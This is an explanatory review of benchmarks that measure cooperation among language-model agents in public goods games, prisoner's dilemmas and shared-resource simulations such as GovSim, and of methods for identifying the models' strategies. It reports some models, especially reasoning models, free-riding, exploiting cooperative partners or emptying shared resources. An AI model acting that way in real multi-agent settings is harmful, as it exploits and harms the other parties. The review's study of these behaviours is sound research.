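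Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation by more than half. This is stronger evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation than a comparison of different models would be. However, the content of the steps may matter as well as their number, because GPT-4o chose the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

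The effect persisted over repeated rounds. Li and Shirado had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o and o1, play the public goods game ten times without telling them in advance that it would repeat. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 stayed at about 20%. In groups with two of each, the rate fell from 58% to below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

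In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, agents could choose between two groups. In one, members could pay a token to give another member a token or take three away, while the other had no rewards or punishments. The agents could not send messages, and the researchers gave them no goal.

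The four chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in the experiment the game is based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69% of its choices, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens and free-rode in 51%.

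However, more reasoning sometimes came with more cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how long it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. At the highest setting, the model also free-rode in 30% of its choices, so the average mixes generous contributions with very low ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the highest setting and o1-preview only once each because of the cost, so both results are tentative.

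All these reasoning models are now old, but recent models still nearly always defect in CoopEval's single-round games from 2026. GT-HarmBench results fall between the floor and the ceiling, with socially optimal outcomes in 61% of cases.

### What moves scores between the top and the bottom

Depending on the game chosen, a researcher could report a floor, a middling score or a ceiling for DeepSeek-V3. The model cooperated in 3% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and 23% of single-round public goods games. It contributed 14.3 of 20 tokens (72%) in the 15-round game and caught 99.5% of the maximum in the fishery.

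The number of rounds is an obvious reason for this, since a selfish agent has reason to hold back only if later rounds may follow, though the groups of o1 mostly defected even over ten rounds. While developing their prompts, Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that models tended to cooperate to influence later rounds, so the researchers had to stress that there would be none.

The effect of the goal is harder to isolate. Gao and Raffo told models to maximise their own points and mostly saw cooperation, whereas Li and Shirado set no goal and saw several models almost always defect. The two studies used different models, so we can learn little about the goal's effect by comparing them. Piatti and colleagues offer better evidence. They let four copies of GPT-4o establish a routine, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The survival rate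 across the three stories fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 to 35 units. Part of the drop may be due to the newcomer not having seen the earlier months.

Models can also misread the goal. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that models often defected to beat the other player, even in games where cooperation was better for both. The researchers corrected this by stating that each player's prize depended only on that player's own points.

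Small additions to a prompt can move a model across most of the scale. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence telling the agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. When Curvo and colleagues used this sentence, GPT-4o-mini's catch rose from 20 tons, the result of emptying the lake in the first month, to the maximum of 120. The sentence states the sustainable catch, so it supplies much of the answer. Shen and colleagues instead told the agents only how they felt about each other, or how far to trust or follow each other. With three agents, switching these relations from all negative to all positive raised GPT-4.1's overall score by about 81 points out of 100.

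Results also depend on how the dilemma is described. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which agents have to remove rubbish, keeping the same mathematical structure. Of the 11 models they tested in both versions, 3 always lasted 12 months in the fishery, compared with 8 in the house. Models that empty the lake at once may therefore still be able to sustain cooperation under another description.

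Communication helps the stronger models. Piatti and colleagues found 22% more overuse among the four best models in GovSim when the agents could not talk. Discussion comes too late for weaker models, because the first harvest happens before anyone speaks, and many groups overfish that month. Instructions for reasoning can partly replace discussion. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and compared two such instructions. The total catch was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others' choices, and 400 when each worked out a division of the resource from its own role and the shared situation. Communication is also not always necessary, since Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens in a game without messages.

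Newer generations of models have scored higher in GovSim but lower in single-round games. The models that lasted longest in GovSim were also the best at working out how much the group could safely take. In single-round games, the models that reason most carefully tend to defect. Both trends would make sense if more capable models were better at finding the choice with the highest payoff. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept giving its points away even after reasoning about the choice, so differences in training probably matter too.

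The table shows where scores fall in each benchmark. "Top" and "bottom" refer to cooperation rates, contributions, or how long the shared resource lasted.

| Benchmark | Setting | Date | Models | Where scores sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Raffo | Prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds | 2026 | Five small open-weight models | Top for three, between for two |
| GovSim fishery, Piatti and colleagues | 12 months, with discussion | 2024 | Chat models up to GPT-4o | Top for two, between for three, bottom for the rest |
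| GovSim pasture and pollution, Piatti and colleagues | Same rules, different stories | 2024 | Same models | Between for a few, bottom for most |
| GovSim fishery, Curvo and colleagues | 12 months, with discussion | 2025 | 12 chat models | Top for three, bottom for nine |
| Modified GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Changed rules | 2026 | Small recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini | Spread from bottom to top |
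| Li and Shirado | Two single-round games | 2025 | Four chat models and their reasoning counterparts | Top for four, at or near the bottom for four |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods game, 15 rounds, with rewards and punishments | 2025 | Four chat models, five reasoning configurations | Mostly between, near the top for Llama-3.3-70B |
| CoopEval | Single-round games | 2026 | Six model configurations | Bottom for recent models, between for GPT-4o |
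| GT-HarmBench | Single-round risk scenarios | 2026 | A range of LLMs | Between |

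## Why can a trivial strategy earn the maximum, and do other outcome measures help?

A player's payoff depends only on the moves the players actually make, whereas a strategy also includes responses to situations that never arise. When no partner defects, an agent that ignores its partners can therefore score as highly as one that would respond to a defection. Measures such as equality or the survival of a shared resource expose other problems, but an agent that ignores its partners can get the maximum score on those too.

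### Three strategies with the same score

Suppose two players play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. *Always cooperate*, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each earn 300, whether they play themselves or each other. None of them defects first, so tit-for-tat never has a defection to copy and grim trigger never has one to punish. Cooperation rates, payoffs and welfare efficiency are therefore identical in all these pairings.

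The strategies no longer all tie when the partner always defects. *Always cooperate* then earns 0 in every round, and its partner earns 500 in total. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each cooperate in the first round, earning 0, and defect in the other 99, which gives them 99 points and their partner 104. These two still tie because they differ only when a partner defects and later returns to cooperation. Tit-for-tat then cooperates again, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

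### What mutual cooperation hides

A memory-one strategy chooses each move based only on the result of the previous round. There are four possible results, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the whole strategy, apart from its first move. The table gives these probabilities for four strategies, using the definitions in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016).

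| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. The memory-one version of grim trigger stops cooperating after its own defection as well as its partner's.

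All four strategies have the same first probability. In 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, an observer sees 99 responses to mutual cooperation and no response to anything else. Eight strategies that never randomise fit this record, since each of the other three probabilities could be 0 or 1. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not solve it, because they would give no information about those three probabilities.

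Language models produce records of this kind. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had models play 15 rounds with the same payoffs. The models exchanged messages and did not know when the game would end. They cooperated in 89% to 95% of their moves on average. At those rates, both players must have cooperated in at least 78% to 90% of rounds, so few rounds can show how a model responds to a defection.

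*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI or human partner, reports the same difficulty. When people could chat with the AI, cooperation was very high, and fewer than one round in six helped to distinguish between strategies. The study still concludes that people who can chat reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The claim about AI partners is tentative because it rests on the treatments that gave the least information about strategy.

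An observer who sees only mutual defection also cannot tell *always defect* from grim trigger, because both keep defecting after it. A model with a very low cooperation rate in a repeated game might have cooperated if its partner had. To find out, researchers need to observe how it responds when its partner cooperates. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures reciprocity as the difference between a player's cooperation after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, which requires examples of both.

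### Rare mistakes

Mistakes can create the missing situations. Suppose each player has a 1% chance each round of making the opposite of its intended move. The four strategies respond to a single mistaken defection as follows.

- Two copies of *always cooperate* carry on cooperating.
- Two copies of win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round, then both return to cooperation.
- Two copies of tit-for-tat take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. They alternate between 5 and 0 until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection.
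- Two copies of grim trigger defect until both make a mistake in the same round, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) calculated how often each result occurs in the long run if mistakes are rare. For two copies of tit-for-tat, all four results are equally common, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Two copies of grim trigger nearly always defect and average close to 1. The other two strategies nearly always cooperate and average close to 3.

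The losses are smaller over only 100 rounds, because the first mistake may come late. The table compares these results with play against *always defect*.

| Strategy | Self-play, no mistakes | Self-play, 1% mistakes | Long-run average per round | Against *always defect*, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 299 | 3 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 300 | 295 | 3 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 262 | 2.25 | 99 |
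| Grim trigger | 300 | 189 | 1 | 99 |

Mistakes separate the strategies' scores, but in self-play the strategy that is easiest to exploit scores highest. Apart from the tie between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, this ranking is the reverse of the one against *always defect*. A benchmark that added mistakes to self-play and changed nothing else would reward models for ignoring defections.

The partner therefore has to change as well. With rare mistakes, *always cooperate* averages nearly 3 per round against a copy of itself. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it averages only about 1.5, while its partner averages about 4. After win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake and earns 5, it keeps defecting until another mistake changes the result. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) lists this ability to exploit unconditional cooperators as a strength of the strategy, along with its recovery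 from errors. But win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against a partner that always defects because it keeps returning to cooperation, so it earns only 50 in the table.

Mistakes also provide information slowly because they are rare. If two unconditional cooperators each make mistakes 1% of the time, each can expect to be the only defector about once in 100 rounds, and both defect together in about one round in 10,000. Kim and colleagues show that an observer needs far more observations than one divided by the error rate to reliably tell *always cooperate* from win-stay, lose-shift. Here that means far more than 100, so a researcher would have to pool many matches.

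### One player's maximum and the group's

"Maximum payoff" can mean the 500 that one player earns by exploiting an unconditional cooperator in all 100 rounds, or the 600 that two players earn together by always cooperating. A benchmark that rewards individual payoff therefore favours a model that can find and exploit a weak partner.

Group payoff has the opposite fault, as play against *always defect* shows.

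| Player | Player's payoff | Payoff of *always defect* | Group payoff | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 104 | 203 | 0.01 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The player that gives its partner everything produces a far higher group payoff than the one that protects itself. Adding an uncooperative partner to a benchmark is therefore not enough if the score is still the group total. Reporting each player's payoff separately for each type of partner shows who gained and who lost.

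Scores based on behaviour can have similar faults. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a "good-partner rating", the share of games in which a player cooperates at least as much as its partner. An unconditional cooperator always gets a perfect rating. Two copies of *always defect* playing each other also get perfect ratings, because neither cooperates less than the other. The study also uses the Eigenmoses rating, which rewards cooperation with cooperative partners and defection against uncooperative ones. This rating is closer to a measure of conditional cooperation, but it requires partners of both kinds.

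### Measures for shared resources

Games with a shared resource offer more outcomes to measure. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe how such a group is doing, and they define four. For N players, T time steps and a total reward Rᵢ for player i, these are:

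efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all rewards)

sustainability = the average, across players, of the mean time step at which each collects its rewards

peace = (N × T − total steps that players spend removed from the game) / T

Sustainability is low if the players collect everything early and then run out. Peace is the average number of players still in the game.

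Early in training, the agents moved at random and collected almost as many apples as they ever would. They then learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as before. Efficiency later recovered to slightly above its original level, while peace kept falling, because the agents had learned to remove one another, which left fewer of them to eat the apples. Efficiency alone barely distinguishes these agents from the untrained ones.

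Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the same formulas for efficiency, equality and sustainability. In one of their games, apples grow only if some players stop harvesting to clean up waste, so they also counted the waste cells that each player cleaned:

contribution = p₁ + … + p_N, where pᵢ is the number of cells player i cleans.

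Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for earning more than others, a simple model of guilt. Groups of five such agents earned a lot, and two of them cleaned regularly. But they call these agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation required the whole group to have the same sense of guilt. This weakness did not show up in the group's reward or contribution, which were both high.

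### Testing the measures on GovSim

GovSim, the simulated fishery described earlier, uses the same equality formula and adds measures of its own. Survival time is the number of months in which the lake holds more than 5 tons. Efficiency compares the group's catch with 50 tons a month for 12 months:

efficiency = 1 − max(0, 600 − total catch) / 600.

Over-use is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable amount. The formula printed by Piatti and colleagues compares each agent's catch with the sustainable total for the whole group, which is 50 tons from a full lake. The published results instead fit a limit of 10 tons per agent. For example, when Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment, five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each in the first month and had an over-use of 100%.

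The table applies the measures to four simple groups of five agents, with a limit of 10 tons each.

| What each agent takes | Months survived | Total catch | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons every month | 12 | 600 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 tons every month | 12 | 300 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 tons for four months, then 20 | 5 | 300 | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 20 tons in the first month | 1 | 100 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

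In the second row, the group leaves 75 tons after each harvest, although the lake could refill from 50. The group scores perfectly on survival, equality and over-use but catches only half of what it safely could. GPT-4o's cautious fishing in Curvo and colleagues' runs gave a similar result, with 98.5% equality but only 59.4% efficiency.

An efficiency score shows the waste but not its cause. The second and third groups both score 50%, although one is too cautious and the other destroys the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies groups with one dominant agent, notes this limitation of its own efficiency score and also reports survival. It calculates over-use separately for the dominant agent and the others, because a group figure does not show who took too much.

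Equality is the least informative measure in this table, because it is 100% in every row. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) found that inequality was lowest after a collapse, when nobody got anything. Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run by Piatti and colleagues, but its equality of 90.7% was close to GPT-4o's 94.4%. Low values are also misleading, because the formula gives 1/N, not 0, when one of N players takes everything. In a two-player game, an equality of 50% means that one player got everything, as *always defect* does against *always cooperate*.

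The efficiency formula also sets the maximum catch at 600 tons, although a group that empties the lake in the last month can catch 650. That group scores 100%, the same as one that leaves the lake healthy, because the formula doesn't count anything above 600. The cautious group's efficiency is 46% when measured against the true maximum of 650. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) leaves efficiency uncapped and calculates it for each round, so a value above 1 means the group is taking more than the resource can sustain.

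Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, computed what was feasible instead of assuming it. Four copies of a model share an energy reserve that refills fastest at half its capacity. Their main score, the reserve gap, is the average proportional shortfall below that level:

reserve gap = average over rounds of max(0, half capacity − reserve) / half capacity.

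A computed plan that served the whole group kept the gap at 0 in every condition, so the agents could have avoided depletion. The search covered only plans with fixed proportions, so it does not establish the best possible result. When energy was plentiful, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all had a gap of 0. In the scarcer of the two main shortage conditions, their average gaps were 0.39, 0.46 and 0.58, respectively.

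Agents that never drew on the reserve could also have a gap of 0, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separately report how much energy the agents had to take from the public grid, along with two measures of damage to the reserve. They do not combine these figures because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

Shen and colleagues' overall GovSim score gives survival time, survival rate and over-use a quarter of the weight each, and total catch and equality an eighth each. If a catch of 120 tons per agent earns full marks for total catch, the group that takes 5 tons each scores 94 out of 100 even though it leaves half of its sustainable catch untaken.

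Reporting every measure separately would reveal this waste, but not the agents' strategies. In the first row of the table, each agent could be taking 10 tons whatever the others do, and the group would still have perfect scores. If four such agents shared the lake with one that always tried to take 20 tons, the stock at the start of each month would fall from 100 to 80 to 40, and the lake would be empty in the third month.

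### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram plots two curves, a player's payoff for cooperating and its payoff for defecting, against the number of other players who cooperate. Hughes and colleagues write R_c(m) for the average payoff of cooperators when m players cooperate, and R_d(m) for that of defectors. If ℓ of the others cooperate, the player compares R_c(ℓ + 1) with R_d(ℓ).

Their definition of a social dilemma requires defection to earn more than cooperation in at least one of two cases: when few others cooperate, which they call fear, or when many do, which they call greed.

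The table gives the values for two four-player games described earlier. In the public goods game, each player has 20 points and the multiplier is 1.6. In the collective risk dilemma, two contributors are enough to avert a disaster.

| Others who contribute | Public goods: contribute | Public goods: keep | Collective risk: contribute | Collective risk: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
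| 1 | 16 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 2 | 3 |

In the public goods game, keeping the points always earns 12 more than contributing them, so the curves never cross. In the collective risk dilemma, contributing earns a player more if exactly one other player contributes, because the second contribution averts the disaster. A model that contributes in this game may therefore be selfish and good at predicting the others, whereas full contribution in a single round of the public goods game cannot be selfish. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that dilemmas generally require more coordination when more players must cooperate before cooperation is worthwhile.

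Schelling diagrams help check whether a benchmark contains a real dilemma, and what kind, but they provide much less information about the models that play it. Hughes and colleagues could not calculate the curves for their apple games directly, so they forced some agents to cooperate or defect by changing what those agents could do. The resulting curves describe the incentives in the game, not what agents would choose freely. The diagram also treats each player as either a cooperator or a defector, so tit-for-tat, which cooperates with some partners and defects against others, has no fixed place on either curve.

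## How can a model's strategy be measured when payoffs are equal?

Researchers can distinguish strategies that earn the same payoff by putting a model in situations that did not arise in ordinary play and recording its next move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models play one another in games of at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so they all earned the same payoff. But when the researchers asked each model what it would do after each possible result of the previous round, the answers revealed five different strategies.

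### Making every result occur

A researcher can estimate the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy by pairing the model with a scripted partner that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, the estimate is the fraction of times the model cooperated in the next round. Suppose a model was the only cooperator in 25 rounds and cooperated again after 15 of them. The estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 0.1, if the observations are independent.

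A script also gives every model the same test, whereas an adaptive partner may treat each model differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses scripted partners for this reason. It also uses the partners' well-known strategies as reference points for mapping the models' behaviour.

However, a script controls only one of the two moves in each result. If a model never defects, the researcher can't observe how it behaves after its own defection, whatever its partner does. The researcher can test this by occasionally reversing the model's move, as if by mistake, or by showing it an invented record of the previous round.

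### Asking about each result

Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R and kept the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They told the model what both players had done in an invented previous round, and the model replied with one letter. They asked the model for a move 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes, and 50 times for the first round.

The table shows the share of cooperative answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the model's average payoff per round in a long game against *always defect*.

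| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Payoff against *always defect* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

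All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, which explains why their games with one another looked the same. They differed most after their own defection, when GPT-4o never cooperated and Claude always did. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger, and Claude's match Forgiver, which defects after a partner exploits it and cooperates after every other result.

Pal and colleagues also used these probabilities to check whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium when two copies play each other. In a game that never ends, all five are. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are. A partner who always defects against Forgiver, for example, earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But because the 5 comes before the 1, any chance that the game will end makes defecting slightly more profitable.

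### Where the models were inconsistent

Theory and experiments with people both suggest that players should cooperate less when a game is more likely to end. Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose. Claude used Forgiver throughout. Llama switched from its forgiving strategy to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned a probability, whatever the probability was. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all four values. Gemini's and GPT-5's strategies were not equilibria at any of them, so a selfish partner could profit from exploiting them even though both models had reacted in the expected direction.

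The researchers also raised the gain from defecting in steps. GPT-5 moved towards *always defect*, and GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger. Claude kept using Forgiver until mutual defection paid as much as mutual cooperation, while some of Llama's cooperation rates rose and fell irregularly. In games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defecting pays more whatever the partner does, but even GPT-5 did not behave sensibly in every test.

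Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's strategy completely. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost always, even though the original prompt already said that their reward was their total points. Adding "Be a saint" made four of the five models always cooperate. The probabilities therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Asking the same question 50 times does not capture this sensitivity, because the researchers chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic.

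Invented records may also distort a model's answers. A model that would never defect first might answer differently after reading that it had just done so than if it had reached that point through play. The live games do little to rule this out, because the models never left mutual cooperation when they did not know which round was last. The games therefore confirmed only the first move and one of the four probabilities.

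One round of memory can be too little to capture a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds to the models, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. GPT-5 was willing to cooperate after its partner exploited it if it had exploited the partner a round earlier. With this longer memory, only Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still had equilibrium strategies. Each extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so ten rounds give more than a million, too many for researchers to ask about them all.

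### Two differences in SODE

*SODE* reduces a model's responses to two numbers. Models play 30-round games against four scripted partners, two generous and two extortionate, with 50 games per partner. The measures are:

regime discrimination = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners

conditional cooperation drop = P(cooperate after both cooperated) − P(cooperate after only the partner defected).

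The stronger generous partner cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the model has cooperated. It also cooperates 18% of the time after the model exploits it and 36% of the time after mutual defection. The stronger extortionate partner defects in the first round. It then cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, 54% after exploiting the model, and never after the model defects. With these probabilities, its long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the model's.

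The table compares *SODE*'s results with the scores that five fixed strategies would get, calculated from the partners' scripts.

| Strategy or model | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | Undefined |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.61 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.89 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 0.97 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
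| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (chat) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen's drop is close to tit-for-tat's, while Llama cooperated more often after its partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. *SODE* concludes that reasoning models adapt to their partners and chat models do not. The evidence for a general difference is weak because it comes from only five small models and Olmo's scores are so close to zero.

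The drop distinguishes unconditional cooperation from reciprocity, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of reciprocity such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. It uses only two of the four memory-one probabilities, and those two are the same for all three strategies. Regime discrimination distinguishes the three, but it gives *always cooperate* and *always defect* the same score. Neither measure is complete without the cooperation rates used to calculate it.

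A higher score is not always better. *SODE* tells models to maximise their total points. Over 30 rounds with the stronger extortionate partner, *always cooperate* earns about 55 points on average and *always defect* earns 30. A model that worked out the partner's rule and followed *SODE*'s instructions would therefore cooperate in nearly every round, but *SODE* would count this as passive compliance. Refusing to be exploited can make sense if the partner might respond by changing its behaviour, but a scripted partner never changes its rule.

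Qwen's written reasoning contains a different mistake. It treats the partner's chance of cooperating as a fixed probability p, which gives an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting. Defecting always comes out ahead because this calculation leaves out the effect of the current move on the partner's later moves. *SODE* then added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its drop hardly changed. The reminder made little difference to Llama, the only other model that received it in this test.

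*SODE* uses the same kind of subtraction to measure responses to reputation. In single-round games, reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with strangers who had a good record than with those who had a bad one, compared with a difference of 37 points for chat models. Telling models that future partners would see their move raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among chat models.

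### Fitting known strategies to a record of moves

If researchers have only a record of past moves, they can ask which known strategies explain it best. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced a method for doing this with human players. It starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, but makes the opposite move with a small probability e. If a strategy correctly predicts m of a player's n moves, the probability of the whole record under that strategy is

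(1 − e)^m × e^(n − m).

The method then finds the error rate, and the share of players using each strategy, that make all the observed records most probable.

Suppose tit-for-tat predicts nine of a player's ten moves and *always cooperate* predicts seven. With an error rate of 0.1 per move, the player's moves are 81 times as probable under tit-for-tat as under *always cooperate*. If neither player ever defects, both strategies predict all ten moves, so the method cannot tell them apart.

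*Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) tested the approach by having people specify their strategies directly. Most chose *always defect*, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Statistical methods could recover these strategies from the players' moves fairly well, but only under certain conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, reports that asking people to design a strategy had a negligible effect on their behavior. This supports asking people directly about their strategies, but Pal and colleagues' live games were too uniform to provide the same check for LLMs.

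The result also depends on the list of candidate strategies. If a player's real strategy is missing, the method selects whichever listed strategy looks most similar. Adding candidates doesn't always help, because short records may not contain enough information to distinguish between many of them. *Playing Against the Machine* used only a few common strategies for this reason.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, applied the method to three older models. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Grim trigger was the best fit for Llama 3 at every level of partner cooperation. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated nearly 100% of the time. Grim trigger was also the best fit for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with uncooperative partners, but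 *always cooperate* fit better once the partner cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds.

This change of label is a sign that neither strategy fits. A strategy should cover every partner, so a model cannot be playing *grim trigger* with one and *always cooperate* with another. Llama 2's cooperation rate climbed steeply when its partner's rate was between 60% and 70%, which suggests a rule based on the partner's overall record, unlike any of the candidate strategies.

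Fontana and colleagues also counted habits such as retaliating after a defection or later returning to cooperation. No model was nice (never the first to defect), forgiving and retaliatory under the same conditions, as tit-for-tat is. But the use of random partners limits what can be learned from these habits. A random partner never reacts, so defecting always earns more and a model cannot build cooperation with it.

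Llama 2's behavior also depended on how much of the game's history the prompt included. Against a partner that always defected, it soon began defecting too. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round history in their main experiments, so those results describe Llama 2's behavior only under that condition.

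### Contribution schedules

In most public goods games, players choose an amount instead of one of two moves, so four probabilities are not enough to describe a strategy. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each participant to fill in a schedule of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other players, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, one randomly chosen member's schedule determined that person's actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully. About a third of the participants were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others gave, and half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more.

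This result counts against some theories of altruism as well as pure selfishness. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that those theories of altruism predict that a person gives the same amount whatever others give.

Researchers can also infer types from repeated play, but the results may differ. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of 134 villages in Honduras, classed 48.4% of players as conditional cooperators, close to the earlier figure. But it classed only 8.5% as free riders and could not assign 40% to any specific type. The participants also differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

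Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave a version of the schedule to three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model. Teo asked each model how much it would contribute at eleven levels of others' giving, 20 times per level, and fitted a straight line to the answers. The slope is the number of extra tokens the model gives when the others' average rises by one. At a typical randomness setting, the slope was 0.18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.27 for the 7-billion model and 0.57 for the 32-billion model. Human conditional cooperators usually have slopes between 0.5 and 0.7, a range that includes only the largest model's estimate. The 7-billion model's estimate is too uncertain to rule out a slope of zero.

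Like *SODE*'s differences, the slope does not measure how much a player cooperates. It is 0 both for a player who always gives nothing and for one who always gives everything.

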